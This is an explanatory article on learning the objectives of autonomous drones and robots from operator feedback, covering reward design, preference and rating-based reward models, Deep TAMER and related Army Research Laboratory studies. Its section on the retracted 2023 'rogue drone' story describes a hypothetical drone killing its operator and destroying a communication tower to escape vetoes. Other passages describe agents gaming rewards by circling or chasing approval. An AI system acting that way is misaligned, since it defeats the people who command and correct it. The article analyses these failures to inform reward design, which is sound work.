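# Learning the objectives of military autonomous systems from operator feedback

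## What it means to learn an objective from an operator

In learning from operator feedback, the people who use or command an autonomous machine judge its behaviour, and a learning algorithm turns those judgments into the machine's objective. The usual alternative is for engineers to write the objective as a formula. That is often hard to do well, and the people who know what good behaviour looks like in the field seldom write the software. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018), a short paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the hope that people will be able to train machines on the spot for the task at hand, without an expert programmer.

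### A drone with a score

Take an unarmed reconnaissance drone that has to search a stretch of country. Several times a second it receives observations (its position, its speed, the camera image) and puts out an action, such as a turn or a climb. The rule that leads from observation to action is its policy, usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers inside. In reinforcement learning nobody writes that rule. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and an algorithm flies the drone again and again, mostly in simulation, adjusting the network so that actions with high scores to follow become more frequent. The aim is the policy with the highest expected total:

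$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The return is the total discounted reward over all or part of a flight. The designers have to include everything they care about in $r$, because the algorithm has no other way to distinguish a good flight from a bad one.

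In this example, which uses invented figures, the reward function adds points for each hectare searched and subtracts points for each percent of battery used and each second spent within 50 metres of a person. A village lies in the middle of the search area, and the drone can fly straight over it, go round it, or never take off. The last three columns give the return of each option under three choices of weights, listed in the order area, battery, people.

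| Flight | Hectares | Battery | Seconds near people | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.1 | Weights 1, 0.5, 1 | Weights 1, 0.7, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the village | 40 | 50% | 60 | 9 | −45 | −55 |
| Round the village | 36 | 60% | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of weights, the best policy flies low over people's houses for a minute, because a second of intrusion is weighted the same as a tenth of a hectare. If the intrusion penalty is ten times larger, the drone flies around the houses, as its designers presumably wanted. If someone concerned about battery use then raises one weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the best policy is to stay on the ground, with the switch happening at 0.6. Rose, White and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a slightly different reward function can often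 produce a completely different policy, even under the same learning algorithm.

Tuning the weights doesn't fix every problem either. If the formula rewards covering ground the camera has already covered, circling one empty field can score as well as searching the whole district. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argue that a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted. They give this as the main reason for wanting something better than hand-written rewards.

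### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known military example of a bad reward function is a simulated drone test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force officer and experimental test pilot, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. Willison (2023) reproduces the passage from the Society's write-up. In his account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so a no-go prevented the drone from earning points, and it attacked the operator. In a further part of the story, which Gizmodo quoted, the drone lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off the strike.

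The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* records that the Air Force denied having run any such test. Hamilton withdrew the account, telling the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* now includes the correction as an update, but its headline still describes a test.

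So the story is not evidence of what any real drone has done, but its arithmetic is sound enough. If destroying a site earns 10 points and obedience earns none, every veto loses the drone 10 points. A penalty for killing the operator discourages one way of avoiding the veto, but the drone can still attack the tower. The story also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the simulator let the drone attack its own side's operator and tower, and that the drone tried those attacks often enough during training to learn from the higher scores, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

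The story does illustrate the burden on the engineer writing the formula, who has to think of the tower in advance. A person watching a recording of the tower strike only has to see that it is wrong, and the methods in the rest of this section all exploit that difference.

### What the operator has to do

Waytowich and colleagues sort the methods by who is in control while the machine learns.

In a demonstration, the operator has full control of the drone while a recorder stores what the drone observes and what the operator does. The algorithm then fits a network that reproduces the operator's actions. Demonstrations demand more of the operator than any other form of feedback. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, point out that the operator may have to repeat the task many times,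 and that the method fails if the operator can't do the task at all. An algorithm can also infer from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning), but many reward functions explain the same flight. For example, an operator who flies around a village may be sparing the villagers or avoiding the power lines.

Intervention is a form of shared control in which the operator watches the machine act and takes over when something is about to go wrong. The operator flies much less than when giving demonstrations, but must pay constant attention and anticipate problems. Goecks and colleagues tried this in a simulator, with a quadrotor that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a pad on top of a ground vehicle. A human first demonstrated some landings. Then the trained policy flew, and the human could override it by holding down a joystick trigger.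 Each override was added to the training data, and the network updated immediately. For the same amount of human interaction, this method performed better than demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average. Their explanation is that demonstrations mostly show flights that are going well, whereas overrides show how to recover from the kinds of trouble this policy gets into. The result comes from one landing task in simulation, where a late override does no physical damage.

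In live criticism, the machine keeps control and the operator signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The operator only needs to understand the goal. Waytowich and colleagues note two difficulties. First, feedback arrives after the action it refers to. The quadrotor in the landing experiment chose an action 10.5 times a second, so an operator who took half a second to react would be criticising a choice about five actions old. Second, people's standards change as the machine's ability changes. An operator may approve of a wobbly hover on the first morning and disapprove of it a week later, which gives the algorithm contradictory scores for the same behaviour.

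The remaining kinds of feedback do not have to be given in real time. The operator looks at segments, which are short recorded clips of behaviour, and either says which of two is better (a preference) or puts a single one in an ordered class such as bad, fair or good (a rating). Researchers disagree about which is easier. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could give absolute scores. Rose and colleagues, whose group works on ratings, reply that comparing two very similar clips is hard and that people find ratings more acceptable. Both can be right, because the difficulty of a comparison depends on how alike the clips are. Ratings can also be imprecise, because two people may put the same clip in different classes, and two clips in the same class may still differ a good deal in quality.

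*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides feedback slightly differently, into generative and evaluative. Demonstrations are generative because the human has to imagine a course of action and then produce it, while comparisons and scores are evaluative because the human only reacts to what is already there. This is probably the distinction that matters for a soldier with ten spare minutes.

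It is less clear which kind of feedback teaches the machine most. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, across ten simulated environments. Descriptive feedback, in which the judge scores a whole class of similar situations instead of a clip, generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task, and in some environments every kind fell well short of training on the true reward. The researchers computed all the feedback from the true reward function, without human participants, so the comparison shows how much information each kind can carry when the judge is ideal, but is little guide to how well each works when the judges are tired people.

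### From judgments to a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every step of hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than any operator can supply. Developers therefore usually start by fitting a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human feedback, to a modest number of judgments. They then train the policy on the reward model's scores, just as they would with a reward function written by an engineer.

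For preferences, the link between judgment and reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the returns that the reward model predicts for two segments, each one the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

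If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%. In chess, a difference in Elo points predicts the chance of winning in much the same way.

The algorithm fits the reward model by minimising the total penalty for bad predictions across all the recorded judgments. If the model gives the first segment a 73% chance of being chosen and the operator chooses it, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the operator chooses the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. When an operator keeps preferring clips in which the drone goes round the village, the predicted reward for going round rises and the predicted reward for flying over falls, without anyone having to decide how many hectares a second of intrusion is worth.

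The formula assumes that an operator's answers reflect a single consistent scale, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that mistakes die away as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%. Metz and colleagues multiply the returns by a number that represents the judge's reliability. At 0, every answer is equally likely to go either way, and at 2, the same one-point gap gives 88%.

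In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the two stages ran at the same time. The policy produced behaviour, the software cut it into clips of one or two seconds, people compared pairs of clips, and the reward model updated while the policy continued to train against it. To pick the pairs, the researchers trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, an approximation that made performance worse on some tasks. The people comparing clips were contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically took three to five seconds per answer and between half an hour and five hours per experiment, and they judged less than 1% of the machine's experience. With this feedback, the system learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

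Giving feedback can take much longer. Metz and colleagues' datasets each held 10,000 segments, and at the contractors' pace 10,000 answers would take between 8 and 14 hours.

A policy that trains hard against a fixed reward model tends to find behaviour that the model scores wrongly, usually behaviour that no one has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human comparisons during training stopped this. A learned reward can therefore still get the trade-off between objectives wrong, and the error is harder to spot than in a hand-written reward. An engineer can look at a penalty of 0.1 and see that it is too small, but a reward model spreads the same trade-off over thousands of network parameters.

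### Recognising, moving and pursuing

"The operator taught the drone" can mean at least three things. Feedback can change what a machine recognises, as when an operator corrects a label and the drone stops classifying a shepherd as a fence post. It can change how the machine moves. It can also change what the machine pursues, meaning which outcomes it scores highly and how it trades them off against others.

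The landing experiment is a clear example of the second. Goecks and colleagues built the vision module by hand, and it passed the policy the position and apparent size of the pad. The demonstrations and overrides taught the policy only which joystick commands to give. The engineers had already set what counts as a pad and that the quadrotor should land on one, and the feedback changed neither. Christiano and colleagues' work with simulated robots is an example of the third. About an hour of comparisons was enough to train a backflip, though it is not at all obvious how to write a reward for one by hand.

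In practice the three are hard to separate. If an operator corrects the shepherd's label, the drone's route will change too, because the penalty for flying near people now applies, even though the objective is the same. A network that maps camera images directly to control commands has no internal boundary between the three. When an operator marks a clip "bad" because the drone flew at somebody, the algorithm may use that one judgment to change how it recognizes people, how early it turns, or how heavily it penalizes flying near them.

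### Three categories of weapon

How much this matters depends on how the machine is allowed to use force. US policy classifies weapons by what happens after someone activates them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines these categories and specifies which weapons need approval from senior officials.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so none of these definitions applies to the reconnaissance drone. The definitions come from the directive's 2023 text.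 The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to issue an updated directive.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with "human in the loop" and the operator-supervised category with "human on the loop". It also shows that hardware alone doesn't determine the category. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But according to its chief executive in 2023, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so users have been running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

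None of the three definitions refers to how the weapon acquired its objective. A weapon that learned its policy from ten thousand operator judgments is still autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, and participants in the UN talks dispute whether those earlier judgments could amount to human control. Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. An operator who has spent a week teaching a machine to recognise that model of tank has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

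The White House memorandum calls the two kinds of influence "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability", the ability to monitor what the system does and correct it. Feedback during training supports steerability, whereas controllability requires a working radio link and an operator with time to use it.

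## Deep TAMER: a trainer's live approval and disapproval

The US Army Research Laboratory expects soldiers to work beside autonomous machines in places neither has trained for. *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* (Conant, 2018) gives search and rescue and surveillance as examples of this work. People cope with unfamiliar surroundings far better than machines do, so the laboratory wanted soldiers to be able to teach a machine on the spot by telling it "good job" or "bad job" while it acts, as they might train a dog. Its first attempt was Deep TAMER, which it developed with the University of Texas at Austin and tested on a bowling game.

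### The original TAMER

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. An agent is any program that chooses actions. Knox and Stone designed TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) for people who can judge a task but may not be able to program or even perform it. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The software learns to predict those key presses, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval.

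Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best automatic methods of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than TAMER could reach, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first 500.

TAMER's predictions were weighted sums of features that a programmer had chosen beforehand, and such features are hard to choose for raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network.

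### From a key press to an action

Some of the learning happens before the trainer gives any feedback and involves no human judgment. The agent sees the two latest frames of the game, which contain 51,200 pixel values. The researchers ran the game with random actions, collected the images, and trained a network to compress each pair of frames into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the picture. The trainer's feedback then trains only a much smaller network, which takes the 100 numbers and predicts the trainer's approval for each of four actions (do nothing, up, down, bowl).

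Call that prediction $\hat{H}(s,a)$ for situation $s$ and action $a$. About 20 times a second, the agent picks

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; \hat{H}(s,a)$$

When the trainer sends a signal $h$, the algorithm has to work out which action it was about. By then the agent has moved on, and there may be dozens of candidates. This is the credit assignment problem. Deep TAMER gives each recent action a weight $w$, the probability that the signal refers to it:

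$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

The action lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$, the signal came at $t_f$, and $f$ is the distribution of human delays. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. At 20 actions a second, that window holds 76 actions, each with a weight $w$ of about 0.013. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce $w\,[\hat{H}(s,a)-h]^2$ for each action.

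Most of those 76 actions had nothing to do with the trainer's verdict. The method relies on repetition to identify the ones that did, because a good throw tends to come before approval, while standing still comes before both approval and disapproval. To get more from each signal, the algorithm stores them all and retrains on them every ten steps between new key presses.

The shape of the window matters a good deal. Agents did worse when the researchers used a distribution from the original TAMER work that peaks at a delay of a fraction of a second. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The equal-likelihood window puts 53% of its weight on delays of more than two seconds, while the older distribution puts only about 1% there. Somebody therefore has to choose a window before training starts that suits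 both the task and the trainer's reflexes.

### Immediate approval and long-run reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the future, but Deep TAMER uses only the approval it predicts for the next action, which amounts to setting the discount $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. If a trainer disapproves of a turn because it leads to a dead end, the disapproval already accounts for the dead end, so the algorithm doesn't need to look ahead for it.

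There is also evidence that adding up approval over future moves can lead to bad behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found from the records of 46 TAMER trainers that 45 had given more praise than criticism, even though some of their agents performed very badly. Suppose a drone is ten moves from its goal and the trainer gives 1 point for each move towards it. Flying in circles earns an average of 0.5 points per move because some of the turns look sensible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, flying to the goal is worth about 9.6 points, because the flight ends there, while circling forever is worth 50. With $\gamma = 0$, the drone compares only the points for the next move, 1 against 0.5, and heads for the goal.

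Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They took models of approval from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on each model. With no discounting, all 19 resulting agents got the worst possible result, while collecting more predicted approval than the cars that reached the top. The 19 people had trained agents that maximized only immediate approval, so they might have trained another kind of agent differently. A follow-up with 42 online trainers and a small maze tested this by setting the discount before training began. Success still fell as the agent gave more weight to future approval. These tasks all end when the agent reaches a goal, and the problem may be milder in other kinds of task.

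Because the horizon is short, the trainer has to supply all the foresight. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a test in a 10-by-10 grid where TAMER faltered when the feedback reflected only the immediate result of each move. In bowling, a trainer can wait to see how many pins fall before giving feedback. But if a reconnaissance drone enters a valley and runs out of battery twenty minutes later, feedback given then can't be applied to the decision to enter, which is far outside the four-second window. The trainer would have had to anticipate the problem when the drone entered the valley.

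*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies Deep TAMER as a method that replaces the task reward with predicted human approval. Knox and Stone note, however, that a model of immediate approval can encode a policy but not the more general goal behind it. An agent that has learned only which turns people approve of can't use the goal to plan another route when its usual one is blocked, so it needs its trainer back.

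### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Warnell and colleagues chose Atari Bowling because the best reinforcement learning systems of the time played it poorly. After days of training, several of these systems scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes.

On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and an expert human player's score after fifteen. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that outplayed them. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and the original TAMER, which had nine trainers of its own, learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for the game, which learned from human demonstrations.

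The Army's announcement called this superhuman performance. The agent did beat the expert's average, but beating the trainers is less impressive because they had played only two games. The more useful finding is that people could teach a skill they didn't have. Deep TAMER's speed also matters, because a real robot can't practise for millions of steps while a soldier waits. The preference experiments of Christiano and colleagues needed about 10 million steps in a simulator while people gave their judgments, whereas Deep TAMER needed only thousands and ran on an ordinary laptop.

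Bowling suits the method unusually well, though, because each throw gives a clear result within seconds and anyone can see whether it was good. The agent also had a network already trained on images of the game. In the new environments the Army envisioned, someone would first have to collect images and retrain that network, or rely on an old one that might not work. Conant quotes Warnell as saying that Deep TAMER no longer needs the expert programmer. That is true for choosing the features, but an expert still had to set up the network, the actions and the delay window.

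### Demonstrate, intervene, then criticise

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which is harmless in bowling but expensive with a real aircraft. The Army laboratory's next project, the Cycle-of-Learning, was meant to avoid this by having the human demonstrate the task before evaluating the agent. Waytowich and colleagues modelled it on how people teach one another. The human first demonstrates the task, then lets the agent try and takes over when necessary, then only evaluates, and finally leaves it to practise using a reward model built from all the earlier feedback. The agent might move to the next stage when it reaches a set score, when the human runs out of time, or when its own actions are expected to earn a better return than the human's.

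The quadrotor landing experiment tested the first two stages with four participants. After ten demonstrations and ten episodes with interventions, the drone landed successfully in 90% of test runs, compared with 76% after twenty demonstrations. Interventions alone did worst, because the drone began with random behaviour that gave participants nothing useful to correct. Goecks and colleagues also gave a reinforcement learning algorithm 1,000 attempts with only a success-or-failure signal, and it never learned to land when it had to manage all four controls. With four participants, the percentages could easily change, but the gap between 20 episodes and 1,000 is unlikely to be due to chance.

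Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues then combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning to land the simulated quadrotor in gusts of wind (*Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, 2019). A quarter of the data in every update came from human demonstrations. In a separate lunar-lander game, the researchers removed the part of the algorithm that pulled the policy towards the demonstrations, and the average score dropped from 262 to −106. The policy seems to depend on human demonstrations long after it has learned to fly.

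The reward in the quadrotor task was a hand-written formula for the distance from the centre of the pad, so here too people taught the drone how to move but didn't teach it the objective. Both experiments left the evaluation stage, where Deep TAMER was supposed to be used, to future work.

### Fifty trainers and a mouse

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Duke University and the Army laboratory, returned to live criticism. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly used fewer than ten trainers, often the designers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm. The trainers moved a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing keys, so the agent received a graded judgment at every step. To correct for delay, the software shifted all feedback back by a fixed time, two seconds in bowling and one second in two maze games (a treasure hunt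 and hide-and-seek).

GUIDE treats the human's judgment as a reward, adds it to the game's own score, and gives future rewards nearly full weight, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The same arrangement produced positive circuits for Knox and Stone. The maze games offer some protection because every step subtracts 1 point and the feedback can't exceed 1, so an agent that wanders while receiving constant approval can at best break even. A task without such a penalty might allow positive circuits.

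After ten minutes of feedback, the agents in the maze games had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without a human. Averaged over all 50 trainers, they beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of that lead came from the mouse, because GUIDE also learned from the game's score, while Deep TAMER learned only from the human. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well, including the one with no human. The researchers had simplified the game so that the agent made one decision per roll and saw the pins fall right afterwards, which removed most of the need for a trainer.

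All the trainers took six short cognitive tests beforehand, and the 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the rest. The tests of mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together were the best predictors overall, and quick reflexes were associated with better results in hide-and-seek. If the same holds for soldiers, two identical machines in one platoon could differ noticeably in ability because different people trained them.

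### Attention and changing standards

Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 signals in fifteen minutes, or roughly one a second, and a soldier who does that can't do much else. Vernon Lawhern, one of the Deep TAMER researchers, told Conant that having a human constantly teach an AI is "infeasible in most situations". The original TAMER ignores silence, because a trainer who presses nothing may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

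GUIDE frees the trainer after ten minutes by handing over to a second network that has learned to imitate them. From then on, the network keeps applying the trainer's judgments as they stood at the handover, including any errors.

Those judgments may have been inconsistent to begin with. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of the 50 trainers and found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. They suggest that trainers reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to make progress. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER tends to forget what it has learned when similar situations receive different feedback.

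Ji and Chen's remedy uses the order of a trainer's scores over a few seconds and ignores their absolute values. Their software takes ten consecutive judgments, covering about five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairwise preferences, counting differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. If a trainer gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 in the first minute, then −0.1 and −0.5 in the eighth, the scores conflict but the preference is the same. With the 15 best-scoring trainers, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt, so it doesn't correct for a trainer whose judgments are poor from one second to the next. Pooling the models of all 50 trainers fixed that, and in the two maze games it also beat an expert-designed reward. But a soldier teaching a machine on the spot doesn't have 49 other trainers to pool with. The experiment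 also reused old recordings, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with live feedback.

The wider field hasn't moved far beyond simulation. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes the research as exploratory, with most human feedback still coming from computer simulations or mock-ups. It also finds that the only safety-related factor researchers commonly measure is the mental load on the person giving feedback. In an undated research posting, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotics Applications*, the Army Research Laboratory seeks someone to build a working proof of concept for physical robots that avoid obstacles, find their way and grasp objects.

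## Rating-based reinforcement learning: scoring one clip at a time

Operators who criticize a machine live must keep pace with it. Deep TAMER's trainers had to watch every second, and the algorithm had to estimate which of dozens of actions a key press referred to. Ratings ease both problems because the operator rates one recorded clip at a time and moves on when ready. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests a complete training method based on such ratings. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio and the Army Research Laboratory developed it, with some funding from the Army and the Office of Naval Research.

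"Rating-based Reinforcement Learning" mainly criticizes the use of preferences. An operator who compares two terrible flights can record which was less terrible, but not that both were terrible or how much they differed. A rating puts each flight on a scale meant to apply to all flights.

### From a rating to a reward model

Like preference learning, rating-based reinforcement learning trains a reward model. Preference learning checks the model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares the predicted returns of two clips. A rating covers only one clip, so the algorithm builds a scale to compare that clip's predicted return with.

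It starts by adding up the predicted rewards over a clip $\sigma$, which gives the predicted return $\hat{R}(\sigma)$. It then finds the lowest and highest returns in the set $X$ of rated clips, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, and rescales all the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde{R}(\sigma) = \frac{\hat{R}(\sigma) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

If the returns run from −4 to 11, a clip with a return of 8 gets 12/15, or 0.8.

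Next, the algorithm cuts the scale into one interval per class. With $n$ classes, numbered from 0 (the worst) to $n-1$, the boundaries are $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$. The algorithm sets them based on how often the operator used each class. Suppose an operator rates five clips as bad, three as fair and two as good. The algorithm sorts the ten rescaled returns and puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. The model therefore predicts five bad clips, three fair and two good from the start, though at first it may assign the wrong clips to each class. White and colleagues chose this rule because people differ in how readily they give top ratings.

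The probability that the operator puts the clip in class $i$ is then

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

When the return lies between a class's two boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and that class gets the highest probability. For the other classes the exponent is negative, and it becomes more negative the further they are from the return. The sharpness $k$ sets how strongly the probability concentrates on the most likely class, and represents how reliable the operator's labels are.

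Last comes the loss, which the algorithm minimises by adjusting the reward model:

$$L = -\sum_{\sigma \in X} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mu_\sigma(i)\, \ln Q_\sigma(i)$$

Here $\mu_\sigma(i)$ is 1 for the class the operator chose and 0 for the others. Each clip therefore adds a penalty equal to the negative natural log of the probability the model assigned to the operator's choice, as in preference learning. This loss is called multi-class cross-entropy.

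With three classes bounded at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a sharpness $k$ of 10, and the clip at 0.8, the exponents for bad, fair and good are −3.73, −0.62 and 0.27. Raising $e$ to those powers gives 0.024, 0.537 and 1.306, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 1%, 29% and 70%. The table also shows results for two other values of $k$.

| Sharpness | Bad | Fair | Good | Penalty if the operator says good | Penalty if the operator says bad |
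|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 35% | 39% | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1% | 29% | 70% | 0.36 | 4.36 |
| 30 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 0.07 | 12.07 |

If the operator rates this clip as bad, the algorithm lowers the model's predicted rewards for what happened in it, relative to other clips. With a sharpness of 30, one press of the wrong button has as much weight as about 180 correct ones, so a high sharpness suits only a careful rater.

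An inner class is most probable when the return is near the middle of its interval, but the two outer classes are most probable at the ends of the scale. In the example, "good" has a probability of 75% in the middle of its interval and 90% at the top of the scale. Fitting therefore pushes the returns of the best clips towards 1 and those of the worst towards 0. White and colleagues say that a class is most probable in the middle of its interval, which is wrong for the outer two, but this mistake doesn't harm the method.

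### Simulated bodies and a synthetic rater

White and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks in which jointed figures in a physics simulator must learn to walk, run, swim or hop. None of the experiments with this method involved a weapon or any military machine.

The rater in the first experiments was synthetic too, a program that looked up each clip's true score in the simulator and converted it into a class using evenly spaced thresholds. The number of classes needed to beat preference learning with an equally perfect judge depended on the body. For a two-legged walker, with 1,000 judgments, more classes helped, and five or six beat preference learning. For a four-legged body, with 2,000 judgments, two or three classes beat preference learning, and more classes made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced thresholds were a poor fit for the four-legged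 body.

One of the researchers then rated clips of a running "cheetah" by hand, using from two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers argue that with eight, it gets hard to give each class a meaning and use it consistently.

### Twenty people, half an hour each way

For the main human test, White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen these simulations: seven for the cheetah, seven for a swimmer, and six for a one-legged hopper that had to learn a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds, using just two classes, and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, in random order, with a break in between.

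Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. With the cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many of the paired clips looked almost the same. In the questionnaires, participants found comparing clips more demanding and more discouraging than rating them, and thought they had done better with ratings. They were evenly split on which method they liked more, and one participant liked preferences better because they were more challenging.

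The evidence on the resulting policies is thinner. Ratings did about as well as preferences with the cheetah, and as well or better on the other tasks, though one participant's cheetah ratings produced a policy that ended with a clearly negative score. Ratings consistently did better than preferences when White and colleagues compared only the three best participants per task, but this is weak evidence because they picked those participants afterwards. An expert's ratings also did better than the same expert's preferences, but the expert was one of the researchers and there was only a single run per task. No score exists for a backflip, so the team watched videos of the best policies and judged that the flip learned from ratings looked more like what they had in mind.

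Two classes is an odd choice here because it was one of the two worst settings in the researchers' trial. It also removes the advantage they claim for ratings in theory, since a choice between good and bad carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between the left and right clips. The study mostly supports the claim that people rate faster than they compare. In half an hour, people gave about 420 ratings, compared with about 260 preferences. At that rating pace, the 1,000 judgments in the walker experiment would take a person 71 minutes.

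### What the successors changed

The original method uses the ratings only to fit the reward model. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also uses them to steer the policy directly. The algorithm summarises the clips in each class as a statistical distribution, does the same for the policy's current behaviour, and pushes the policy away from every class except the top one. The push has a weight of 1 for the lowest class and halves with each step up. The printed update has a minus sign that would pull the policy towards the bad clips, presumably an error, since the text describes the opposite.

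RbRL2.0 beat the original on the walker with any number of classes from three to six, and on the four-legged body with four, five and six. But on the cheetah it did slightly worse in three of the four cases. The most striking result is an average score of 742 for the four-legged body with five classes. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for the walker with four classes, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake. Wu and colleagues don't say whether people or a program gave the ratings.

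Rose and colleagues tuned eight of the method's settings without changing the method itself, using synthetic ratings and only a few runs per setting. A sharpness near 1 worked best in most cases. Replacing the activation function, a standard component of the neural network, raised the cheetah's score with two classes from 130 to almost 300. They also shifted the synthetic rater's thresholds to imitate stricter and more lenient people, which changed the quality of the policy. So the rater's strictness affects what the machine learns even when the rater never makes a mistake.

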